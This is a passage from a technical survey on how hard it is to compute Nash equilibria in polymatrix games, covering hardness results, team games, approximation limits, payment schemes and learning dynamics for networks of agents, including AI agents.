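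The bound helps little in finding an exact equilibrium. Payoffs written with many digits can differ by tiny amounts, so the number of improving changes can be exponential. Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a coordination polymatrix game is PLS-complete. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing a network with weighted edges into two sides so that moving any single node to the other side would not increase the total weight of the edges between them. This becomes a coordination game if each node is an agent that chooses a side, and both agents on an edge receive its weight when they choose different sides.

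Mixed equilibria might be easier to find, because every pure equilibrium counts as a mixed one and there may be others. The problem of finding one is in both PLS and PPAD, and therefore in CLS. Cai and Daskalakis left open whether it has a fast solution. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, cite two later results showing that closely related problems are as hard as anything in CLS. One problem involves congestion games, in which agents share resources that get worse with use, and the other involves stationary points of quadratic polynomials. Neither result settles the case of coordination networks, because a quadratic polynomial can contain the square of a variable, which would correspond to an agent playing against itself, and the proof for congestion games uses payoffs that add up over groups of five agents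 instead of pairs.

### A stable outcome that is not the best

Six agents form two triangles, and a single edge links one agent in the left triangle to one in the right. Each agent picks convention A or B, and two neighbours receive 1 each if they pick the same one. The left triangle has settled on A and the right on B. Neighbours match on all six edges inside the triangles, so the total payoff is 12. If everyone used A, the two agents on the linking edge would match too, and the total would be 14.

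No agent will switch first. The linked agent on the right receives 2 from its triangle, and if it switched to A it would receive only 1, from the link. The other two agents on the right also receive 2, and either one would receive nothing if it switched alone. The table shows what happens if the right triangle switches anyway, starting with the linked agent.

| Agents on the right now using A | Matching edges | Total payoff |
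|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 |
| The linked agent | 5 | 10 |
| The linked agent and one other | 5 | 10 |
| All three | 7 | 14 |

The total has to fall before it can rise, and the linked agent bears part of the loss. The shortfall can also be much larger than 2. If a match on A paid 10 and all six agents used B, an agent switching alone would still get nothing, so the total would stay at 14 when it could be 140.

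In the original game, where either kind of match pays 1, all six agents flipping fair coins is another equilibrium. Each agent's neighbours are equally likely to use A or B, so it has no reason to prefer either. This equilibrium is easy to find, but on average only half the edges match and the total payoff is 7. Finding the outcome with the highest total payoff is harder than finding a stable one. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* includes a proof that maximising the total payoff of a polymatrix game is NP-hard.

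### Mixing cooperation with rivalry

Most pairs of agents share some interests and conflict on others. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Two agents each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The payoffs below come from *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, with the first agent's payoff first in each cell.

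| Actions | Payoffs | Coordination part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0 |
| C, D | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| D, C | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| D, D | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

The last two columns split the game into a coordination game and a zero-sum game. In the coordination game, both agents receive the average of their two payoffs. In the zero-sum game, each receives its own payoff minus that average. The same calculation splits any edge game.

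If two agents could share both a coordination game and a zero-sum game, networks of these games would include every polymatrix game. Finding a Nash equilibrium in such networks would then be PPAD-complete, as it is for polymatrix games in general. Cai and Daskalakis showed that the problem is PPAD-complete even when each pair of agents shares at most one game. Their proof replaces each agent in the original game with a pair of twins and uses a third agent, the copier, to make the twins play the same mixed strategy.

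The copier plays a zero-sum game against each twin, and every agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The copier does best by playing 0 if the first twin is more likely than the second to play 0, and by playing 1 if the second twin is more likely to. If the first twin were more likely to play 0, the copier would play 0, and the first twin would then lose an amount *M* by playing 0 instead of 1. *M* is large enough to outweigh everything the twin could gain elsewhere, so the first twin would never play 0, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out the second twin being more likely to play 0, so in equilibrium the twins play 0 with equal probability. The copier doesn't distort their choice, because any incentive it gives one twin comes with an equal and opposite incentive for the other.

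Let *u* and *v* be neighbours in the original game. The first twins of *u* and *v* play the coordination part of their edge game with each other, and so do the second twins. The first twin of each plays the zero-sum part against the second twin of the other. Both twins of *v* use the same strategy, so each twin of *u* faces the same incentives as *u* did in the original game. A game with 100 agents becomes one with 300, and any equilibrium of the larger game gives an equilibrium of the original.

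The players in this construction can be divided into three groups, with all the first twins in one, all the second twins in another and all the copiers in the third. Every game within a group is then a coordination game, and every game between groups is zero-sum. Dividing the players into three such groups therefore doesn't make the problem easier.

### Rivals who keep score differently

Finding a Nash equilibrium can also be hard when agents are pure rivals, if they value what they are fighting over at different rates. A two-player game is strictly competitive if any change of mixed strategies that helps one player hurts the other. Every such game can be made from a zero-sum game by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adding another constant. With two players, it is as easy to solve as a zero-sum game, but Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding a Nash equilibrium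 in a network of strictly competitive games is PPAD-complete.

The reason is that two strictly competitive games can add up to a coordination game. Given any payoff table *A*, suppose the first agent receives 2*A* and the second receives −*A* in one game, and the payoffs are swapped in the other. Each game is strictly competitive, but each agent receives *A* in total. The copier again lets the two games be placed on separate edges.

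If the network has no cycles, unequal rates can be corrected by rescaling payoffs. Suppose the inspector loses twice whatever driver 2 saves in the parking game. Doubling all of driver 2's payoffs makes that edge zero-sum again and doesn't change what driver 2 wants to do. On a tree, one can start from any agent and work outwards, correcting each edge in this way. In a cycle, the rescaling that corrects an agent's edge with one neighbour may be wrong for its edge with the other.

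### A third player who balances the books

If payoffs need not be additive, a game whose payoffs sum to zero across all players can also contain cooperation between some of them. Adding a third player who has a single action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. The third player doesn't affect the other two, so the equilibria are those of the original game. Finding an equilibrium of an unrestricted two-player game is PPAD-complete, so finding one in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard.

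This trick fails in polymatrix games because the third player's payoff generally can't be split into a separate payoff from each agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the third player would receive −1.2 if both agents cooperated, −1 if exactly one did and −0.4 if neither did. If this payoff could be split, the first and last values would add up to twice the middle one, but they add up to −1.6 rather than −2. As with the miners and thieves, a third player whose payoff can be split balances the pair's payoffs only if the pair's own game is constant-sum apart from terms that don't affect either agent's choice, and linear programming can already handle such pairs.

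### Two teams

Cai and Daskalakis left open the case of two groups, with coordination inside each and zero-sum games between them. There was some hope that this case would be easy to solve because two-player zero-sum games are, although three-player ones are hard. A team differs from a single player because its members share a payoff but randomise independently. If they could randomise together, each team would act as one player and the game would be an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

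When each agent has two actions, a single polynomial describes the contest. Each variable is the probability that one agent plays its second action, and each term involves one agent or two neighbours. One team tries to lower the polynomial's value and the other to raise it. At an equilibrium, no agent can move the value in its team's favour by changing its own probability, although several teammates changing theirs together might.

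Hollender and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding an equilibrium is CLS-hard, even if the members of one team don't interact with each other. Their proof requires the error ε to be exponentially small. So unless every problem in CLS can be solved quickly, no method can quickly reach many digits of accuracy, but a reasonably fast method could still exist for lower accuracy. They found one for teams whose opponents don't interact with each other. Its running time grows with 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy takes about 100 times as long.

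*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding an equilibrium is CLS-hard even with three agents, when two teammates with many actions face one adversary whose payoffs force them to play alike. The paper also considers symmetric equilibria, in which both teams play the same way, between two evenly matched teams of three. Finding one is PPAD-complete at an accuracy ε that is only inversely polynomial, meaning that 1/ε grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. This matters for training methods that start both teams in the same state and update them by the same rule, because they can only reach symmetric equilibria.

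The two-team question remained open until June 2026, when *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* proved that finding any equilibrium, symmetric or not, is PPAD-hard. The hardness holds at inversely polynomial accuracy, with two actions and at most three neighbours per agent. It also holds for two agents against two if each agent has many actions. A separate group, Anagnostides, Panageas, Sandholm and Yan, reached similar results at the same time.

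The 2026 proof starts with polynomials whose terms multiply up to three variables, and shows that minimising them over some variables while maximising over others can encode any problem in PPAD. Because an edge joins only two agents, the proof then replaces each cubic term with quadratic ones that have nearly the same slope. The replacement can't be exact, because a quadratic problem always has a solution in rational numbers and a cubic one may not. Finally, the proof makes several copies of each variable, and adds opposing variables to hold the copies close together, so that no variable multiplies itself or appears in more than three terms. Each variable can then be an agent and each product an edge.

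The table compares known results for different kinds of team. "High accuracy" means that each extra digit of accuracy should add only modestly to the running time, while "lower accuracy" allows it to grow as a fixed power of 1/ε.

| Network | High accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One team without opponents | In CLS, hardness unsettled | Fast, by one-at-a-time improvement |
| One team against opponents who don't interact | CLS-complete | Time grows with 1/ε² |
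| Two teams with coordination inside both | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard |

Coordination on both sides rules out a general method at lower accuracy, so a team of programs is in a better position when it faces separate opponents than when it faces another team.

### How rough an approximation is still hard to find

An inversely polynomial error tolerance shrinks as the network grows, but a user may be content with a fixed one, such as 1% of each agent's payoff range. Aviad Rubinstein proved that some fixed tolerance exists below which finding an approximate equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete. His proof doesn't give the value of this tolerance, and working it out would yield an extremely small number. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) point out in *PURE-CIRCUIT* that this left open the possibility of a fast method with an error of 0.001, which would probably satisfy most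 practical needs.

They obtained a useful number by inventing a simpler hard problem, called Pure-Circuit. Its input is a circuit of logic gates whose wires may form loops, and the task is to give each node the value 0, 1 or "neither" so that every gate is satisfied. The NOT and AND gates behave as usual when their inputs are 0 or 1. Labelling every node "neither" would satisfy all of these gates, so the circuit also has a PURIFY gate, with one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it. If the input is "neither", at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

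An agent with two actions can stand for a node. Playing one action for certain represents 0, playing the other for certain represents 1, and mixing represents "neither". For a NOT gate, the output agent receives 1 if it plays the opposite of the input agent. For a PURIFY gate, the first output agent receives 1/3 for matching the input agent on 0 and 1 for matching it on 1, and the second has these rewards reversed. If the input agent flips a fair coin, the first output agent averages 1/6 from playing 0 and 1/2 from playing 1. The gap is 1/3, so this agent must play 1 for certain if it may only use actions that are less than 1/3 worse than the best.

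That last condition is stricter than ε-Nash equilibrium. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, every action that an agent plays with positive probability has an expected payoff within ε of its best action's. An ε-Nash equilibrium limits only the agent's average loss, so the agent may occasionally play a very bad action. Deligkas and colleagues found the exact threshold at which well-supported equilibria become easy to compute in polymatrix games with two actions per agent. When each agent's total payoff is scaled to run from 0 to 1, finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/3, even if each agent has at most three neighbours, but can be done in polynomial time at ε = 1/3.

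The method that achieves 1/3 repeatedly finds an agent with an action that is within 1/3 of its best whatever the others do, fixes that action, and adjusts the neighbours' payoffs. When no such agent is left, each remaining agent flips a fair coin to choose its action.

This works because coin flips keep both actions of each remaining agent within 1/3 of the best. The agent's payoff from action 0 minus its payoff from action 1 always lies between −1 and 1. This difference must exceed 1/3 in some cases and be below −1/3 in others, or the method would have fixed one of the actions. Because payoffs are additive, each neighbour raises the difference with one action and lowers it with the other, whatever the others play. The difference is therefore highest when every remaining neighbour plays the action that raises it, and lowest when they all switch. Coin flips give the average of these two values.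 One is between 1/3 and 1 and the other between −1 and −1/3, so their average lies between −1/3 and 1/3.

For ordinary ε-Nash equilibria with two actions, Deligkas and colleagues proved hardness only for ε below about 0.088, and the method above achieves ε = 1/3. It is not known whether the problem is easy or hard between these values, for example at ε = 0.2.

*Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) shows how much harder approximation is without additivity. If payoffs can depend on the neighbours' actions in any way, the threshold for well-supported equilibria with two actions is 1 − 2/(2ᵈ + 1), where *d* is the largest number of neighbours who affect any one agent. It is 3/5 with two neighbours, 7/9 with three and 0.998 with ten. A tolerance of 1 allows any strategies, so with many neighbours it is hard to find anything much better than an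 arbitrary choice. In a polymatrix game the threshold stays at 1/3 however many neighbours there are. For ordinary ε-Nash equilibria without additivity, every tolerance below 1/2 is hard to achieve, while 1/2 can be achieved by having every agent flip a coin. Additivity therefore makes approximation easier even in networks where exact equilibria remain hard to find.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the network has a simple shape. Deligkas and colleagues report that a fast exact method exists for two-action graphical games on paths and cycles. For polymatrix games on trees, other researchers have found approximation methods that take somewhat more than polynomial time, but finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete when each agent has 20 actions. Linear programming solves constant-sum polymatrix games on any network, so how neighbours affect each other's payoffs matters more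 than who is connected to whom.

### Relying on a mediator

One way around these results is to settle for a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends actions to the agents. Such equilibria can be computed efficiently even in games whose Nash equilibria are hard to find. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* describes two drawbacks, which are that the agents no longer choose independently and that they have to trust the mediator to draw from the agreed distribution.

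A mediator can help the two triangles by recommending convention A to everyone. It can't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent told to cooperate always gains by defecting. The only correlated equilibrium there is mutual defection, where each agent gets 0.2. Correlation makes an equilibrium easier to compute, but not necessarily better.

### Paying one another to cooperate

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, by Mingyang Liu, Gabriele Farina and Asuman Ozdaglar, proposes that agents pay each other, with no money entering or leaving the group. Before play begins, each agent promises to pay others if they keep to prescribed strategies.

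Suppose the prescription in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both agents to cooperate. Each would receive 0.6 but could get 1 by defecting, a gain of 0.4. So each promises to pay the other 0.4 for cooperating, which offsets the gain from defecting. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 0.6, three times what mutual defection would give. Each agent is willing to make the promise because it would lose 0.6 if the other defected.

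The general scheme has the same two conditions. The payments an agent expects must cover its largest possible gain from deviating, and no agent may promise more to any set of recipients than it could lose if they all deviated. In an arbitrary game with 20 agents, checking the second condition means checking more than 500,000 sets of recipients for each payer. In a polymatrix game, losses from different neighbours add up, so checking the 19 possible recipients one at a time is enough.

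Additivity also makes suitable payments easy to find. If an agent pays each neighbour according to how much that neighbour's action benefits it, the neighbour has a reason to care about both their payoffs. With such payments on all edges, each agent's incentives follow the total payoff of the network, much as they follow the potential in a coordination game. The agents can then raise the total in small steps. For payoffs between 0 and 1, this provably brings the error to at most ε within 36*n*²*m*/ε² steps, where *n* is the number of agents and *m* the largest number of actions. For 100 agents with two actions and an ε of 0.1, that is 72 million steps, each of which is a simple calculation.

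Another version covers agents that learn from the payoffs and payments they observe. Its guarantee is much weaker, because the error bound shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of rounds. Halving it can take 64 times as many rounds.

The scheme avoids the hardness results by changing the game, but its climb can stop at any outcome that small changes don't improve. For example, it could leave the two triangles on different conventions, with a total of 12, because no single agent's switch raises the total. Payments can support the best outcome once somebody has found it, but finding it is NP-hard.

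The promised stability is also limited, because the proof treats each agent's decision about payments and its later choice of action as if different agents made them. A real agent could gain by withdrawing its payments and then changing its action as well. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar give a two-player game in which no payment plan can make the best outcome stable against this. They can restore full stability in any finite game, but only with a mediator who makes the payments and the strategies binding together, so agents again need a trusted third party.

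Even the version without a mediator needs some way to hold the money until everyone has acted and to check who complied. Compliance is easy to check if the prescription is a single action, but harder if it is a mixed strategy, because one observed action doesn't reveal the probabilities behind it. The agents also need a means of payment that they all value on the same scale.

### Hard in the worst case

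All these hardness results are about the worst case, and they matter only if PPAD and CLS contain hard problems. Nobody has proved that they do, although Hollender and colleagues point to evidence from cryptography. Even if they do, a particular network of AI agents may be easy to solve. For example, suppose every edge in a network is the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Each edge mixes cooperation with rivalry, the combination that makes networks hard in general, but the equilibrium is obvious at any size because everyone defects.

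The games in the proofs are also unusual. In the construction with twins, the stakes between a copier and a twin exceed all others by a factor that grows with the network. For an original game with 100 agents, they are more than 300 times the most that any twin can receive from one neighbour and that neighbour's twin. But games can be hard without extreme stakes. In the Pure-Circuit games, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each agent has two actions and at most three neighbours, so a designer can't rule out hardness by keeping each agent's situation simple. These games are hard because their wiring encodes a circuit chosen for its difficulty. Markets and schedules don't usually arise in that way, and only experiments on realistic games can show how often they are hard.

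Hardness limits what anyone can guarantee about a whole class of networks. If a learning rule that a computer can simulate efficiently brought agents close to equilibrium quickly on every two-team network, the computer could solve a PPAD-hard problem quickly by running the simulation. So if PPAD contains hard problems, every such rule will fail to get close to equilibrium in a reasonable time on some of these networks, even if it does well on the rest.

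## Theorems about agents that learn by repeated play

If agents in a constant-sum polymatrix game use no-regret learning, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, so they don't need to solve a linear program to find one. Whether the strategies they actually play also converge depends on how they learn and on what they see after each round.

An agent with bandit feedback sees only the payoff of the action it took. An agent with full feedback sees its payoff vector, which lists what each of its actions would have earned on average against the others' current strategies. Some theorems assume that agents know more, such as the payoff tables or everyone's strategies.

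### Why average play approaches equilibrium

The proof by Cai and Daskalakis needs only arithmetic, whereas the earlier proof by Daskalakis and Papadimitriou relied on a fixed-point theorem. Suppose the payoffs add up to zero and the agents play *T* rounds. Let *xᵗ* be the list of mixed strategies in round *t*, and *x̄* the list of each agent's average strategy over all the rounds. As before, *uᵢ*(*s*, *xᵗ*) is agent *i*'s average payoff from action *s* when the others follow *xᵗ*. The regret of agent *i* is

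*Rᵢ* = maxₛ Σₜ *uᵢ*(*s*, *xᵗ*) − Σₜ *uᵢ*(*xᵗ*).

Additivity simplifies the first term. The payoff from *s* is a sum over neighbours, and each part is linear in that neighbour's strategy. Adding up over the rounds therefore gives *T* times the payoff from *s* against the neighbours' average strategies. The best fixed action in hindsight is also the best response to *x̄*. If *bᵢ* is the payoff from that best response, then

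*Rᵢ* = *T* *bᵢ* − Σₜ *uᵢ*(*xᵗ*).

Now add up the regrets of all the agents. Their actual payoffs cancel in every round, which leaves

Σᵢ *Rᵢ* = *T* Σᵢ *bᵢ*.

The agents' payoffs under *x̄* also add up to zero, so Σᵢ *bᵢ* is the total gap of *x̄*, the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. The total gap therefore equals the sum of the regrets divided by *T*. Each agent's possible gain is at least zero, so none can exceed the total. If every agent's regret is at most *g*, the average strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = *ng*/*T*. The same bound holds if the payoffs always add up to some other constant, because subtracting a constant from an agent's payoff doesn't change its regret.

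Both assumptions are necessary for this argument. Without additivity, an agent's payoff can depend on how often two neighbours act together, which can't be determined from their separate average strategies. The actual payoffs cancel only if their total is constant.

As an example of the bound, suppose 100 agents have two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. A regret bound quoted in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* implies that the optimistic method described below, with a suitable step size, keeps each agent's regret over *T* rounds to at most 2√(*T* ln 2), whatever the others do. After 2.8 million rounds, this limit is about 2,800, so ε is at most about 100 × 2,800/2,800,000 = 0.1. A simulator can run that many rounds, but programs that negotiated once an hour would need about 320 years.

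The usual ways of training neural networks don't guarantee low regret, although simple learning methods achieve it with full feedback and others achieve it more slowly with bandit feedback. A deployed model whose weights no longer change also may not adapt when other agents do. The equation for the total gap is still useful because it holds however the agents chose their actions. Someone who knows the payoff tables can compute every agent's regret from a log of play, then use the equation to calculate exactly how far the average strategies are from equilibrium.

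### What happens on a given day

Agents' average strategies can be close to an equilibrium even when their strategies are far from it in every round. Suppose A and B play matching pennies, and A wins if the pennies match. In equilibrium, each shows heads with probability 1/2. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which A's and B's probabilities of showing heads exceed 1/2. Heads is the better choice for A when *b* is positive and the worse choice for B when *a* is positive, so suppose that in each round A adds *b*/10 to *a* and B subtracts *a*/10 from *b*.

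Each round multiplies *a*² + *b*² by 1.01. The agents circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, and their distance from it doubles about every 139 rounds. If A starts at 60% heads and B at 50%, after 300 rounds their probabilities of heads swing between about 5% and 95%. The swings nearly cancel over a full circle, so each agent's average probability of heads is much closer to 50% than its probability in a typical round.

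An optimistic method also uses the latest change in payoffs. In this example, A would use *b* plus the latest change in *b*, and B would do the same with *a*. The distance from equilibrium then halves about every 137 rounds. The best-known optimistic method is optimistic multiplicative weights. Under ordinary multiplicative weights, an action's probability grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. The optimistic version counts the latest payoff twice.

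Last-iterate convergence means that the strategies themselves approach equilibrium. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (October 2026) proves how fast this happens for a family of methods that includes optimistic multiplicative weights. In harmonic games, with small enough steps, a measure of the distance to equilibrium falls at least as fast as a geometric sequence. The paper also proves that in polymatrix harmonic games, the ordinary versions of these methods move away from every fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one where every agent gives every action a positive probability.

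The matching-pennies example shows why. If the agents adjusted continuously, they would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. An ordinary update takes a straight step along the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. An ideal update would use the payoffs at the strategies the agents are about to reach, and would end slightly inside it. Nobody can compute those payoffs in advance, but optimistic updates approximate them. In a polymatrix game, the payoff vectors are linear in the strategies. This lets us prove the outward drift, and it guarantees a technical condition that the convergence theorem otherwise has to assume.

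### How harmonic games relate to zero-sum networks

In every harmonic game, each agent can be assigned a fully mixed strategy so that the weighted gains and losses from each agent switching alone to its assigned strategy add up to zero across agents, whatever they are currently playing. The assigned strategies form an equilibrium.

Every zero-sum polymatrix game with a fully mixed equilibrium is harmonic, with all weights equal to 1. The paper proves this for two players, and a similar argument covers networks. If each agent plays an equal mix of its current strategy and its equilibrium strategy, additivity makes the total payoff the average of four totals, according to whether each agent and its neighbours use current or equilibrium strategies. Because the game is zero-sum, the total for the mix is zero, as are the totals when all agents use current strategies or all use equilibrium strategies.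 The other two totals therefore sum to zero. In one, each agent's current strategy faces the others' equilibrium strategies. Agents at a fully mixed equilibrium are indifferent among their actions, so this total equals the equilibrium total, which is zero. The remaining total, which adds up what each agent would receive if it alone switched to its equilibrium strategy, is therefore also zero.

The parking game is not harmonic, because driver 2 always parks on L in the game's only equilibrium. The October 2026 theorem therefore does not apply, although average strategies still converge in this game.

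Payoffs in a harmonic game need not add up to a constant, but this adds little generality for polymatrix games. Subtracting from each agent's payoff what its listed strategy would have earned against the others' current strategies leaves its incentives unchanged, because the agent can't influence that amount. After multiplication by the weights, the new payoffs add up to zero and are still additive. Apart from terms that affect nobody's choices, a polymatrix harmonic game is therefore a zero-sum network game in which agents measure their payoffs on different scales.

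### How fast the strategies settle

The geometric rate depends on the game and on where the agents start, and it can be extremely slow. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, earlier work proved that no single bound on the convergence speed of optimistic multiplicative weights holds for all two-player zero-sum games, even games of the same size.

The same paper gives a method that avoids this problem in every zero-sum polymatrix game. Each agent runs a learning method in the background and plays the running average of the strategies it has produced so far, instead of computing that average only afterwards. The background method still needs the payoff vectors that would have arisen if every agent had played its background strategies. By additivity, the agent's actual payoff vector in round *t* is the average of the first *t* of those vectors. The agent multiplies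 it by *t* and subtracts *t* − 1 times the previous round's actual vector to obtain the newest one.

When optimistic multiplicative weights runs in the background, the error after *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, so halving it takes about twice as many rounds. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. It also holds in every round, so agents can't meet it by playing badly until the end and then switching to the average.

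These rates require full feedback, meaning that each agent learns what its other actions would have earned. A developer who trains all the agents in a simulator can compute this, but a deployed bidding program usually learns only what its own bid earned. For this more limited feedback, called bandit feedback, the paper proves an error of order *T*^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error can take 32 times as many rounds. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that there is little research on last-iterate convergence with noisy feedback, even for two players.

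The running-average method also requires every agent to follow it, starting in the same round. One company could arrange this for its own agents, but independent vendors in a market would have no particular reason to adopt it.

### No learning rule suits every network

Outside constant-sum games, rewiring a network can make a successful learning rule fail. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, studied rules that use an agent's own payoff vectors, and may keep a memory of them, but don't use the other agents' payoffs. They first proved that, for any fully mixed equilibrium that is isolated from other equilibria and satisfies a regularity condition, some rule of this kind brings the agents back to it after a small disturbance. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly.

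But the right learning rule can depend on the network. Suppose four agents each choose one of four actions arranged in a circle. Agents 1 and 2 each gain by matching the action of the agent they respond to, agent 3 by choosing the action opposite the other agent's, and agent 4 by choosing the action just before the other agent's. In the first network, agent 1 responds to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. In the second, agents 1 and 4 respond to each other, as do 2 and 3. The payoff tables are the same, and in both networks everyone choosing each action with equal probability is an equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma proved that no smooth learning rule can be locally stable in both networks if it must remain at the equilibrium once there, both in these games and in slightly altered versions of them. A rule is locally stable if small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially.

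The proof examines the matrix that describes how small deviations evolve. If all small deviations die out, every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so the size of the matrix determines the sign of its determinant. Rewiring the network exchanges the columns for agents 2 and 4. Three numbers describe a strategy over four actions, so the exchange takes three column swaps, which together reverse the sign of the determinant. The matrices before and after rewiring have the same size but determinants of opposite sign, so at most one of them can be stable.

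This is consistent with the results for constant-sum games. In the first network, agent 2's action affects agent 1's payoff but agent 1's action doesn't affect agent 2's payoff, so the total payoff need not be constant.

Full feedback is again easiest to provide in a simulator, although Toonsi and Shamma also extend their positive result to bandit feedback. The negative result matters more for deployment because it still applies to agents that observe less. A developer who tunes a learning rule until a group of agents converges can't assume the same rule will work when the agents get new partners, even if the payoff tables don't change. The theorem doesn't rule out convergence for agents that know the network and choose their rule accordingly.

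### Counting actions instead of tracking agents

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each agent assumes that the others will randomise according to the frequencies of their past actions, and picks a best response. These frequencies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum polymatrix games and in coordination networks. In coordination networks, agents who take turns improving their payoffs also eventually stop switching actions. But an agent that doesn't know its payoffs in advance may have to learn them for every combination of the others' actions.

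Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, reduced the number of payoffs an agent has to learn in anonymous games, where its payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. With five agents and three actions, an agent has 243 payoffs to learn if it tracks everyone separately and 45 if it tracks only the counts. In their version of fictitious play, each agent records how often each set of counts has occurred and responds to those frequencies.

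The two kinds of record can lead to different beliefs. Suppose two other agents both chose L on half of the past days and both chose R on the rest. An agent that tracks them separately assigns probability 1/4 to both choosing L, while an agent that tracks how many chose L assigns it probability 1/2. In a polymatrix game, the best response is the same under both beliefs, because it depends only on the average number of agents choosing L, which is one in either case. Kara and Başar proved that the two methods therefore produce identical actions in every round, and that one converges exactly when the other does. If payoffs are not additive, the actions can differ, and it is not known whether the counting method still converges whenever fictitious play does.

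When payoffs are additive as well as anonymous, the table can be even shorter. With three actions, it needs only nine numbers, one for each combination of the agent's own action and one other agent's action. The counting method doesn't use additivity.

Agents need to observe the counts and, in the basic version, know their own payoffs. Programs that choose among roads or servers could plausibly get the counts from published traffic or load figures. In a second version, agents estimate noisy payoffs as they play, and the frequencies of their actions come close to equilibrium when those of fictitious play would. The proof assumes that all agents experiment at random in the same rounds, and independent programs would need a shared signal to do that.

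### When actions change the situation

Agents often affect future opportunities as well as current payoffs. A Markov game represents this with a set of states. In each state the agents play a game, and their actions may influence which state comes next. Suppose the parking game lasts ten days, and how much drivers save depends on which street has roadworks. The state is then the location of the roadworks.

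In each state, the last day is an ordinary zero-sum polymatrix game, so linear programming can solve it. The solution gives the state's expected value for each agent, and these values add up to zero. On the ninth day, an agent's payoff is what it receives that day plus the expected value of the next state. If this total is also additive across pairs of agents, linear programming can solve the ninth day, and then each earlier day in turn.

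Whether the game is additive depends on how the state changes. If the inspector's visit determines where the next roadworks will be, the game remains polymatrix, because the inspector is a neighbour of both drivers. If driver 1's choice determines where they will be, that choice affects driver 2's future payoff, so the network needs an edge between the drivers. If the roadworks move only when both drivers park on R, the inspector's future payoff depends on the two drivers' actions jointly, so the game is not additive.

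Ma (2026) states the general condition on transitions between states in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*. The next state must behave as if one agent were picked at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and that agent's action alone then determined the odds of each next state. Only an agent that is a neighbour of all the others can be picked. If there is no such agent, actions can't affect the state. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) shows that a Markov game has transitions of this form and zero-sum polymatrix payoffs exactly when the game in each state is zero-sum polymatrix once future values are included.

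Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, independently studied the case where one agent controls the transition in each state. They proved that, as in the one-shot game, if each agent keeps its own part of a coarse correlated equilibrium and randomises independently, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Existing algorithms for coarse correlated equilibria therefore find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently.

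Ma proved that agents can also reach an approximate Nash equilibrium by updating their strategies for all days and states together, without solving a separate game for each. The method combines optimistic updates with a small bonus for randomising, which gives the agents a single equilibrium to converge to. With *N* agents, *H* days and *A* actions each, the final strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium after about *N*²*H*³ log *A*/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

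But every agent must know all the payoffs and transition probabilities and see everyone's current strategy in each round. A developer training a group of agents in its own simulator could give them this information, but competing companies would rarely reveal so much.

All these positive results assume a fixed last round. If the game continues indefinitely and later payoffs are discounted, finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even when the payoffs and transitions meet the conditions above. In a stationary equilibrium, each agent's strategy depends only on the current state. A trained network that takes only the current state as input plays such a strategy, so the hardness result applies to many agents that run indefinitely. Agents can avoid this problem by planning up to a distant cut-off after which payoffs hardly matter, but their strategies must then depend on the round as well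 as the state.

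## Computer experiments with solvers and simulated learners

Solvers find a close approximation to an equilibrium within seconds on most polymatrix games generated for testing, even in classes whose worst cases are probably intractable. Finding an exact equilibrium takes much longer. Simulated learners are less dependable and may converge, cycle or behave chaotically, depending on the payoffs, how much each agent explores and how many neighbours it has.

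### Two ways to search for an equilibrium

*An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Igwe and colleagues, 2016) compared an exact solver with an approximate one. The exact solver took 26 months of processor time on 188,000 games, while the approximate solver took 2.7 months on 213,000 games.

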